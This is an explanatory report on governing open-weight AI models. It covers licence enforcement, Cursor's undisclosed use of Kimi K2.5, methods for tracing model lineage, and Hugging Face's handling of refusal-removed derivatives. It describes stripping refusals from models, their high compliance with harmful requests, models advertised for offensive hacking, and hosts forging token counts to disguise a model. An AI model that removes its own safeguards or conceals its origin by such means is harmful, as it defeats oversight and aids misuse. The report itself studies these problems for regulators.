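| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |
| Qwen | Mostly Apache 2.0 | Only in a separate policy that the licence doesn't mention |
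| DeepSeek | Mainly MIT | None in the MIT licence; some models have come with DeepSeek's own restrictions |
| Cohere's open-weight models | A non-commercial licence with an addendum | Yes |

A company choosing between two similar models has good reason to prefer the one with a licence its lawyers already know. A developer that keeps its licence restrictions may therefore lose users to one that drops them, while gaining little practical control.

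If ChatBIT's makers started again today, they could use Muse Glimmer. According to Davison, it has 30 billion weights, more than twice as many as the version of Llama 2 they used, and runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Its Apache 2.0 licence would allow them to use it for military work, though export controls and other laws might still apply.

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the 816 billion weights of a much larger model, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training before release and said that the model met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework. Unlike a use policy, safety training affects the answers that even people who never read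 the licence get, at least until they retrain the model.

### What use policies can still do

A bank that wants to build a product on Llama will ask its lawyers to read the licence. The lawyers are unlikely to recommend breaking the policy in the hope that Meta has no copyright, because even a lawsuit the bank wins is slow and expensive. Henderson and Lemley accept that licence terms may influence companies for this reason. They also cite research showing that people feel they should keep to a contract even if a court wouldn't enforce it.

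Use policies can also shape what people in the field consider acceptable. Many AI researchers take licence terms seriously, and one reportedly left Google because he thought its alleged use of ChatGPT-generated data broke OpenAI's terms. In response to doubts about enforcement, Chae and colleagues point to reputation, reports from other users and removals by hosting platforms, which can cite a breach of licence as the reason.

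American developers can also make people agree not to produce hateful or false speech with their models, even though the US constitution protects much of it from government bans. Henderson and Lemley see this as a reason to enforce some narrow terms, but they worry about letting a few large companies decide what information people can get from AI.

The same terms can deter useful work. Llama 3.2's licence forbids removing the model's safety measures, with no exception for researchers testing how well those measures hold up. A careful university may therefore call off such research, even though someone planning a crime would ignore the licence. Some licences forbid all medical advice, which could rule out helpful products as well as dangerous ones.

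A use policy also doesn't change how a model behaves by default. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though their developers' policies restricted such advice. A policy against false information wouldn't make a model truthful, and a chatbot could flatter millions of users without any of them breaking the licence.

### Whose rules a licence enforces

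Meta wrote the rule against military use, decided that ChatBIT had broken it and then made exceptions for armies it was willing to help. Many Americans would probably agree with all three decisions. People elsewhere might prefer that no army used Llama, or that their own army could use it too, but neither they nor their governments had a say in these decisions. A public body is not a party to the licence, so it generally can't sue under it or stop Meta from changing the terms for the next model.

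Governments could take a larger part in licensing. NTIA considered having a government agency review and approve model licences before developers publish the weights. California has gone further with its AI Transparency Act, which requires developers to put hidden labels in AI-generated content and to make their licensees keep the labelling working. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled the labelling, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

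Under the California act, elected lawmakers set the standard and the developer passes it on through its licence. The duty to stop also comes from the act itself, so it may matter less whether the developer owns the weights. But the developer still has to discover the change, and someone who got the model from a stranger may never have had a licence that the developer could revoke.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that governments should ban harmful uses directly. A law against making sexual images of people without their consent applies to everyone within its jurisdiction, whether or not they have seen a licence, and prosecutors can enforce it even if the developer does nothing. Lawmakers, unlike Meta, also have to answer to voters. But investigators would still have to find the people responsible, and no American law could have made the Chinese army delete ChatBIT.

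## Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5: finding out what a product is built on

ChatBIT's makers named Llama 2 in their paper, so readers knew whose licence applied. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model may leave out the model's name. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a popular AI tool for programmers, launched a model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

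### How the name came out

Cursor announced Composer 2 on 19 March as a "frontier-level" coding model. At the time, Cursor had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

Within hours, a developer who posts on X as Fynn intercepted a request from Cursor's program to its servers and read the model's identifier. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that it included "kimi-k2p5-rl", which pointed to Kimi K2.5 plus reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Cursor had blocked such interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again. (The Decoder credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery, but VentureBeat and a thread on Cursor's own forum both point to Fynn.)

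Several Moonshot employees then posted that Cursor had not asked them for a licence. They soon deleted the posts, as the blogger deepakness recounts in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. He said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Aman Sanger, a co-founder, calling the omission "a miss". On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on a software blog. Moonshot said that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 under an "authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for others.

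Cursor has since been open about the base model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing candidates on its own tests, trained it further, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning to adjust all the model's weights.

### What the licence asked for

Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 under the permissive MIT licence with one added condition, which a user quoted in the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. If a commercial product uses the model or a derivative and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, the company behind it must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 on the product's user interface.

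Cursor had far fewer than 100 million users, but the newsletter Natural 20 put its revenue at a reported $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue threshold.

Cursor has admitted that it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 and left the name out of the launch. The claim that Cursor broke the licence is only an allegation. Moonshot was free to agree different terms with Fireworks, and Moonshot's statement doesn't mention the display requirement. Some people also speculated that Cursor paid for permission only after Fynn's post spread. The deleted posts would fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if the employees hadn't heard about the arrangement with Fireworks.

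Moonshot has since tightened its terms. Under the licence for Kimi K3, which Willison describes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), a business that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot should therefore learn more about who is running its model, though the public may not.

### Why an overseer needs the name

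When Cursor announced Composer 2, CAISI had already published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model that looked much less censored in English than in Chinese. A government office choosing a coding tool that week might not have cared about politics in such a tool. It might well have wanted to read the evaluation and run its own tests in both languages, but Cursor's announcement gave it no reason to do so.

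Security is probably a bigger concern for a program that writes software. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that hostile prompts designed for a base model work better on its derivatives than prompts designed for unrelated models. It also cites a method for finding backdoors (hidden misbehaviour that a particular input sets off) that is less reliable without the base model's weights. If researchers found such a flaw in Kimi K2.5, a regulator who didn't know that Composer 2 was built on it would have no reason to warn Cursor's users. Tse and colleagues worry that flaws in a few popular base models could cause failures across many products at once.

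An inspector could use old tests of Kimi K2.5 only to decide what to check in Composer 2, because Cursor's training, like Perplexity's, may have changed the model's answers.

### Labels and token counts

A model's lineage is the chain of models it came from. The easiest way to learn it is to read the model's label, such as the base model listed on its Hugging Face page. Ogawa and colleagues point out that this entry is optional and that nobody verifies it. Honest people also get it wrong, for example by re-uploading someone else's files and leaving the field empty. Composer 2 had no such page because Cursor offers it only as a hosted model.

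An outsider can sometimes learn more by counting tokens. Each model has a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it, and related models often share one. Many APIs report the number of tokens in a request because customers pay by the token. An investigator can send the same texts to two models and, for each text, subtract one count from the other. If the tokenizers match, the difference should be the same for every text, because it comes only from the hidden instructions that each company adds.

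Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, used this method on Ox Alpha, a model that an anonymous developer released on 20 August 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Users had tried about 300 times to make the model identify itself, without success. Ox Alpha's token count was exactly 75 higher than GLM-5.3's on short and long texts in Chinese and English. On 23 August, this constant difference and the model's advertised specifications pointed to the GLM-5.3 line. Z.AI confirmed three days later that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash.

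The long texts were essential because three unrelated models had also looked like matches on short texts alone. The result also shows that a shared tokenizer does not prove that one model's weights came from another's, since GLM-5.3-Flash has a completely new internal design.

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) reports weaker results from a broader test. Chen set a cut-off score that correctly classified 12 pairs of models as related or unrelated, then applied it to 12 new pairs. Six of the new pairs gave no usable result, mostly because the services limited the number of requests or left out token counts. Among the other six, the method recognised two of the four related pairs. It correctly rejected both unrelated pairs, but two pairs are far too few to show that false alarms are rare.

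A dishonest host can also forge the token counts. Xi simulated this by running a Kimi model under GLM-5.3's name and changing the reported counts to match GLM-5.3's. The false label passed the token test. The substitution was exposed only because the model identified itself as Kimi when asked, which a more careful host could have prevented through training or instructions.

### Planted fingerprints

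A developer can prepare for these disputes before it publishes a model. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes one method, in which the developer fine-tunes the model to give a set reply to a secret prompt. If Moonshot had done this to Kimi K2.5, it could have typed the prompt into Cursor and looked for the reply, without needing Composer 2's weights.

A correct reply would be very strong evidence of the model's origin, since an unrelated model is unlikely to produce it by chance, but a wrong reply would prove little because further training may have erased the fingerprint. A single accuracy figure would therefore not mean much. Tse and colleagues consider such signals harder to keep in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. A regulator would also depend on the developer to plant the fingerprint and share the secret. Once the secret became public, anyone hiding a model's origin could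 train the model to stop giving the reply.

### Comparing weights and answers

An investigator who has both models' weights can measure how similar they are. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a derivative usually stays closer to them than an independently trained model would be. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, but Composer 2's weights are private. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that a developer who suspects that another model was derived from its own could first compare the two models' behaviour and then ask a court for access to the other model's weights.

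Comparing models' answers requires only the ability to ask them questions. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) is an unusually large study of this kind, and it relies on the fact that language models are bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, each model gives some numbers more often than others. The study put ten such tasks (including numbers, colours, animals, cities and a coin flip) to 165 models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, usually 30 times each. The 326,047 responses cost $34.44.

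For each pair of models, Bruckner measured how much their answers differed on each of the 40 combinations of task and language, then averaged the results. The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical patterns of answers to 1 for patterns with nothing in common. Assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbour was correct 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

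The method was better at checking a specific claim, such as whether a service runs the model it advertises. With the full set of questions, its equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at one cut-off it wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. With about 120 questions, the rate rose to 10.6%. If a regulator screened 1,000 honest companies using the full set, it would wrongly flag about 73. That is accurate enough for deciding which companies to question, but not for imposing a fine.

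Bruckner also found that a flagship model sold under a company's own brand gave answers indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. This resembles the Composer 2 case, though similar answers alone can't show how the similarity arose. The test can also miss real matches. In 10 of 34 comparisons of the same model at two different hosts, the answers differed too much for the method to count them as a match. Bruckner also left out specialised coding models and models that can't turn off their hidden reasoning, so it's unclear how well the method would have worked on Composer 2.

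Ogawa and colleagues tried to establish which model came from which. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and models later fine-tuned from it keep some of that increase. The researchers built 25 small family trees from three base models and seven training tasks, and their program picked the correct parent 74% of the time. In a tree of seven models, guessing would be right about 17% of the time. But the program reached 74% only when it had the training examples, and the method assumes that the investigator has every model in the tree. It also can't handle merged models, which have more than one parent. An auditor with legal powers might obtain most of these examples and models from Cursor, but an outsider could not.

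Further training and compression affect these kinds of evidence differently.

| Evidence | After further training | After compression or pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Accurate if the modifier fills it in | The same, though re-uploads often lose details |
| Token counts | Usually unchanged, because most fine-tuning keeps the tokenizer | Usually unchanged |
| Planted fingerprint | May fade or disappear, according to Shang and colleagues | Pruning can damage marks stored in the weights |
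| Similarity of weights | Survives light fine-tuning better than extensive training | Removing whole parts of a model can hide the link |
| Similarity of answers | May weaken as behaviour changes | May weaken, and can also vary between hosts |

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that extensive continued training, which Cursor did, can obscure the resemblance between two models' weights. *Stemma* (2026) raises a similar concern about comparing models' answers and reports more consistent results from a new method. Token counts might have been the most reliable evidence for Composer 2, if Cursor's service reported them honestly. Xi proposes using token counts to test branded products but has not yet tested one.

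### A duty to name the base model

Fynn found Kimi's name because Cursor had forgotten to hide it. A law could instead require companies to name the base model and its exact version wherever they describe their own model.

The paperwork would take almost no effort, since Cursor already knew what it had built on. Embarrassment is the larger drawback. The Decoder suspects that Cursor kept quiet to avoid admitting that it could not build a frontier model from scratch, and VentureBeat adds that some customers are wary of Chinese technology. Some of those customers might leave for poor reasons. But a company's wish to look more self-sufficient than it is seems a weak reason not to tell users what its software is built on.

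A product's brand name does not reliably show which model it is built on. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026). Grok is also the name of SpaceX's own family of models, but according to the product page, Cursor's *Composer*, the newer Composer 2.5 still starts from Kimi K2.5, with 85% of the computing now going into Cursor's own training.

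According to the same page, Cursor learns from users' interactions and releases improved versions of Composer several times a day. A notice naming Kimi K2.5 would stay correct through all of these updates but wouldn't show what had changed.

For a company like Cursor, the duty would be fairly easy to enforce. It has a public name, paying customers and employees who know the truth. A regulator could ask for its training records and compare them with those of Fireworks, which hosted the work. The statistical tests could help it choose whom to ask. A false statement to 50,000 business customers would also be a serious risk for a company to take. The threshold could be much lower than Moonshot's $20 million a month, because even a small software company can write one sentence. (European law has a separate test, based on computing, for when a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's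 duties.)

Anonymous models are harder to trace to a base model. Big Pickle, a model on the coding service OpenCode Zen, had been available for more than eight months without a named developer when Xi examined it in August 2026. Xi could narrow it down only to a likely family, with low to medium confidence, because the available access did not include token counts. A law could require services like OpenCode Zen to find out who supplies a model and what it is based on, even if they don't publish that information.

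That still doesn't cover someone who uploads a derivative under a false name or shares it privately, since a regulator would have nobody to question or fine. The uploader may also have started from a file whose label was missing or wrong, and so not know the model's full history. A strict duty would mostly burden hobbyists who already try to label their models properly, because anyone with something to hide could leave the field blank.

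## Hugging Face and the review of popular derivatives

A regulator may be unable to question an anonymous uploader, but it can turn to the site that publishes the files, which has a name, staff and the ability to take them down. For most open-weight models, that site is Hugging Face. In September 2026, the American chip company Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), reported that the site had more than 18 million users and over 3 million models. No public body could examine all of those models, but it might start with the small number that people download far more than the rest.

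### What the platform can do

Hugging Face has options between leaving a model up and deleting it. Uploaders can make visitors accept conditions before they download the files. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes audience labels, a way to flag problems, and fuller documentation for the most-downloaded models. The company can also disable access to a model, remove it, or suspend or close the uploader's account, according to an August 2026 copy of its rules in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. (ConductAtlas tracks changes to companies' terms.)

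Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company to remove content "at our sole discretion" if it has a concern, and to close an account without giving a reason.

The same terms limit what a removal achieves. Anyone who publishes a model on an open page gives every other user a permanent, irrevocable licence to copy and adapt it through the site. When an account closes, Hugging Face does not delete the copies that other users have made. This makes sense for ordinary collaboration, since a company that builds on someone's model doesn't want to lose it when that person leaves. But it means Hugging Face has to find and remove each copy separately to take a model down, even on its own site.

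### What the rules say about altered models

A refusal-removed model, often called "uncensored", is a derivative altered so that it no longer declines harmful requests. Hugging Face's content policy does not clearly forbid such models.

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the Hugging Face rules that come closest to covering models with their refusals removed. They ban content designed to damage or break into computer systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model that answers every question will also answer questions about malicious code, but its maker may have built it for another purpose. A clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* lets Hugging Face act against other kinds of content as machine learning advances. The company could therefore remove these models without changing its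 policy, but uploaders can't tell from the policy whether it will.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found similar models still on the site in November, including another GLM-5.3 derivative whose page described it as built for offensive cybersecurity. The uploader of the deleted model still had a second altered GLM-5.3 on the site, which visitors could access only after accepting conditions. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

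If the company was judging models by how uploaders describe them, it did so inconsistently. Uploaders could also easily avoid such a rule by giving the same weights a less conspicuous name.

### Who decides

Hugging Face's own staff moderate content, and in-house teams drafted the 2023 version of the content policy. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explained that the company preferred users to settle disputes among themselves and would intervene only when necessary.

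The reporting system reflects that preference. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who reports a model must choose a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and the report then opens a public discussion. This works well for a wrong licence or a broken file, but it is a poor way to report that a model is unusually good at helping criminals, because it advertises the model.

An uploader who disagrees with a removal can complain to Hugging Face. ConductAtlas quotes the policy as saying that the uploader can then go to an out-of-court settlement body certified under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law on how online services handle content. Outsiders therefore have a limited role, and only after Hugging Face has made its decision under its own rules.

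Huang promises that Hugging Face will remain open to models from every developer and won't require Nvidia's chips. Nvidia still has a commercial interest in a large supply of open models, because people buy chips to run them. That is a reason not to leave the rules entirely to the company, although it may still moderate well.

Outsiders know little about how often Hugging Face acts. The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish moderation data at least once a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Public information about refusal-removed models comes mainly from individual cases, such as the October removal. A yearly count of reports, removals and successful appeals for such models would show whether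 that case was typical.

### How willing altered models are to help

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. The search found 8,608 repositories (pages holding a model's files) from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025.

Sokhansanj then put 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones. The requests included criminal instructions, election disinformation and ways around regulations, mostly in plain language with no attempt to trick the model. The altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Size made little difference, since some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion.

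GPT-5 judged whether the models had complied, and its verdicts matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers, so the scoring looks reliable. The selection of models is less reliable, because twenty models are a small sample of 8,608 and five are too few to represent unaltered models. The search terms also included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models that were trained to write fiction and not altered specifically to remove refusals.

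Compliance also doesn't guarantee useful help, since a small model may give criminal advice that doesn't work. But as base models improve, so do the versions with refusals removed. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

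### Why people want them

A novelist may want a model that will write a convincing murderer. A security researcher may need one that will analyze an attack without refusing, and a researcher studying refusals needs one that doesn't refuse for comparison. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* quotes experts who see legitimate uses for such models in cybersecurity, catching criminals and simulating terrorist attacks for police training. Ordinary users also complain that chatbots refuse harmless questions.

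NPR also reports worrying uses, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. The share of users with such plans is unknown.

In May 2026, NPR counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered using one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

### 3,471 models and 8,164 copies

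*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security firm 10a Labs, gives the most detailed account of how these models spread. It covers models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026.

10a Labs searched for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, checked known uploaders' pages, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. This left 3,471 original refusal-removed models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, plus some merged models and training data sets. There were about 2.4 compressed copies for each original.

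Altering models and making compressed copies were mostly done by different people. At least 1,055 accounts had altered models, and 61% of those had published only one. At least 1,011 accounts had made compressed copies, but only 24% of the accounts that altered models had also done this. The people making copies used whatever was publicly available and seemed not to need any arrangement with the original makers.

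The copying was much more concentrated. Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies, the largest with 2,905, the second with 936 and the third with 364. The largest takes requests from the public and has had roughly 3,000 discussions about them. The third has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. Only about 6% of those had their refusals removed, so the account's owner may barely notice them.

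Accounts published about 89 original refusal-removed models a month until October 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, as new software made removing refusals much easier. Of all the entries, 41% had 3 to 8 billion weights, a size that a decent laptop or home graphics card can usually run.

These counts are approximate. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how many refusal-removed models its search missed. The search would tend to miss models whose makers didn't advertise the change, models on Chinese hosting sites, and models shared privately.

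### Why removing one page leaves the model available

Suppose someone alters a popular open-weight model and publishes the result, N. A second account compresses N and uploads a copy that runs on a laptop. A third person adds a copy to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama has its own registry, from which users can fetch a model with a single command. A programmer then publishes an application on GitHub with instructions to install N through Ollama, and a few hundred people do so.

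Hugging Face now deletes the original page. The compressed copy remains on the site under a different account. The company can delete that too, but it has to find it first, and searching for identical files won't help because compression has changed the contents. Hugging Face can't delete the copy on Ollama's registry, so the application goes on working. A second request, to Ollama, might stop new installations, but it wouldn't remove N from the computers of the few hundred people who already have it.

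10a Labs describes a larger, real case in which the second-largest copying account disappeared from Hugging Face, along with all 936 of its models, after the researchers collected their data. They write that copies of the models persist elsewhere, but they don't report how many they could still find, or whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account.

Acting against the accounts that copy models would probably work better than pursuing those that alter them, because only a few of the copying accounts are large. But it would not be enough by itself. If Hugging Face removed the three largest accounts, 3,959 compressed copies would remain. That is slightly more than one per original on average, though some originals would lose every copy and others would keep several. Other accounts might also start making copies, since compressing a model is routine.

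10a Labs also searched GitHub for software that used or recommended refusal-removed models, and found 1,643 such applications. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%. 10a Labs, which had used GPT-5 to help sort the models, classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking. The other 75% could be used for good or bad purposes.

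Ollama appeared in the introductory notes of 43% of these applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. This suggests that many programmers choose whatever is easiest to install, although a mention doesn't prove that the model came from Ollama's registry. One family of altered models accounted for 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs thinks this was mainly because it was readily available through Ollama.

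The timing supports this, because new applications began to rise faster in mid-2025, as Ollama's service matured and months before the surge in newly altered models. They went from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Interest in all kinds of AI software was also growing, so Ollama is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even so, a regulator who dealt only with Hugging Face would miss the service that application makers mention most.

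### Reviewing only the popular models

Suppose a public body wants to check the default behaviour of widely used models, including derivatives. It decides to review every model the first time it ranks among the week's 200 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures needed to estimate the workload. Four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face, and the team had access to its internal download records. They took the 200 most-downloaded models in each of the 265 weeks from June 2020 to August 2025. Because many models stayed on the list for months, the weekly lists included only 2,875 different models.

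| Models on Hugging Face | Number | Share of models | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 200 in at least one week | 2,875 | 0.15% | 49.6% |
| Never in the top 200, but with at least 200 downloads in total | About 848,000 | 45% | 48.0% |
| Fewer than 200 downloads in total | About 1.03 million | 55% | 2.4% |

The public body would have had 200 new models to review in the first week and about ten a week after that, an average of about eleven a week over the whole period. If each review took two people one week, it would need around 20 reviewers after clearing the initial backlog, a number a national regulator could afford.

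For this effort it would examine models responsible for about half of all downloads, including some derivatives. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the account with the most downloads belonged to the community around LM Studio, a program for running models at home. That account repackages other developers' models and had 16.4% of the downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. A review of popular models would therefore include some of the compressed copies that people run. This matters because compression can change a model's answers, as it did with R1 1776.

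The reviewers could also skip many of the 2,875. The three most-downloaded models in Longpre and colleagues' adjusted ranking analyse images or text and don't hold conversations, so testing them for flattery would be pointless.

But 49.6% overstates the coverage because it includes downloads from before a model first reached the top 200, when the public body would not yet have looked at it. People would often have downloaded thousands of copies by the time the review began. The public body could then publish its findings or ask Hugging Face to add a warning, which would help later visitors to the page.

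The review would also miss nearly all refusal-removed models. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories, with figures missing for 837 of them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, had 38.4 million downloads by itself. The altered repositories averaged about 5,500 each, so most would never come near the weekly top 200. A reviewer could study the Qwen model closely without seeing any of the versions people had altered to be more dangerous.

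### What downloads don't measure

Automated downloads inflate some of the figures. Longpre and colleagues cite a popular program for running language models, whose automated tests repeatedly download a small, old model that hardly anyone uses. They reduce the problem by counting one download per user per day and, in some of their rankings, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. A public body would need Hugging Face's cooperation to make similar corrections, because the public counts are less precise.

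Some models have far more users than downloads, since a cloud company might download a model once and run it for a million people. Sokhansanj therefore treats download counts as a measure of distribution, not of the number of users.

Copies can also hide a model's popularity, because Hugging Face counts downloads separately for each repository. If ten accounts publish compressed versions of the same model, it could be very popular without any of its pages reaching the top 200. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit a derivative's downloads to its base model, and a public body could add up the copies' downloads in the same way, provided uploaders name the base model correctly. An uploader could also try to push a rival's model over the threshold with fake downloads, or publish their own model under several accounts to stay below it.

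Popularity predicts some harms better than others. If a model flatters its users or gives one-sided answers about an election, the damage grows with the number of people who use it, so it makes sense to review the most popular models first. But a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers can do harm after a single download, so the public body would need another way to find such models.

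### How a public body could take part

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has already prompted Hugging Face to change its terms. It warned the company that Australians were using models from its site to make sexual images of children. The new terms require uploaders to take steps to minimise the risk of people using their models for child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company must also enforce this rule when it learns of a breach. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

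eSafety calls platforms like Hugging Face "gatekeepers" and compares them with app stores. The August 2026 copy of the content policy in ConductAtlas contains the new duty, which applies before a user uploads anything. eSafety was dealing with material that is illegal almost everywhere, so agreement on the standard was easy. Few companies would accept a foreign regulator's views on flattery or political balance as readily.

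A public body could begin by publishing its criteria. It might reserve removal for models that meet a narrow legal test, such as those clearly designed for crime. A label with the test results would be more appropriate for a lawful model that flattered its users. Uploaders could then predict how their models would be treated, which they can't do under Hugging Face's current policy.

The public body could also combine the review of popular models with random samples of the rest. If 1% of a group of models had some fault, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The public body could use the sample to estimate roughly how common the fault was, although it wouldn't find most of the faulty models. For severe risks, it could search directly for models advertised as refusal-removed, as 10a Labs did, and test the most capable.

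Uploaders would need a right of appeal to someone outside both Hugging Face and the public body. The settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act could be a model, but if the public body had ordered the removal, the appeal should probably go to a court. People who report models also need a private way to do so and a reply to their reports.

The largest redistributors could have extra duties. In 10a Labs' data, a threshold of 100 compressed copies would cover at least five accounts, which together made about 56% of the copies. These accounts could be required to name the exact base model, state clearly that its refusals have been removed, pass on safety warnings, and delete a copy if the public body has lawfully ordered the removal of the original. They could automate much of this, since they already use software to convert models in bulk.

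The duties should stay fairly light. 10a Labs says that a student owns one of the three largest accounts and that a self-described team runs the largest. If a regulator required them to run expensive safety tests on every model, they might stop converting even harmless ones or move elsewhere. It would make more sense for Hugging Face to run the tests, since it has the computers and now a very rich buyer.

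### Censorship, mistakes and other hosts

Critics would call such a review censorship. The maker of a program that removes refusals from models told NPR that a very small number of companies already decides what AI may say. If governments add their own demands, Hugging Face may find it easier to delete anything controversial than to defend it.

R1 1776 is a good test of this worry. A rule against removing a developer's safeguards could have covered it, depending on who decided what counted as a safeguard. A narrower rule against models designed for serious crimes would not have covered it. Published criteria and outside appeals would help, but they can't make a government's standard fair if the government doesn't want it to be.

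The more practical objection is that searches make mistakes. Of the 17,727 pages 10a Labs' search found, 30.3% were false positives. A wider search would have a much higher share. Suppose a program that was right 95% of the time screened all 3 million models on Hugging Face, and 12,360 of them were relevant, the number 10a Labs found. The program would correctly flag fewer than 12,000 models and wrongly flag about 149,000. A person would have to check each flagged model before removing it.

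Even accurate removals could make later searches harder. Both 10a Labs and Sokhansanj found models mainly because uploaders labelled them honestly. If honest labels lead to deletion, uploaders will leave them off, and users will be less likely to know what they have downloaded.

Users could move refusal-removed models from Hugging Face to other hosts. When Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users organised to copy them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. NPR reports that the maker of the refusal-removing program is already working to keep it available if hosting platforms take refusal-removed models down.

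Moving a model still inconveniences the people who want it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from distributing the results to everyone. The GitHub evidence also suggests that convenience matters, because applications multiplied when models became easier to install. If the easiest sources stopped offering a model, some programmers would probably use a different model, though anyone determined to get a copy still could.

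## Civitai and models that imitate real people

The models of real people that users copied to Hugging Face came from Civitai, an American site for sharing image-generation models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that Civitai had about 3 million registered users by November 2024. The site hosted tens of thousands of models that imitated identifiable people, mostly women. In May 2025 it banned them all, because it needed a payment processor and the ban was a condition of further talks.

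### How an add-on gives a model a face

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. It can draw a convincing face but is less good at drawing a particular person. Users can improve the likeness by adding a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file of numbers that adjusts the weights of an existing model.

Suppose one of the model's tables of weights has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. Full fine-tuning could change all of them. Training a LoRA leaves them unchanged and adds two thin tables, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which together hold only 16,000 numbers. The software multiplies the thin tables to get a full-sized table of adjustments, then adds it to the original. Because the add-on is small, it is quick to train and easy to copy, but it does nothing without a base model.

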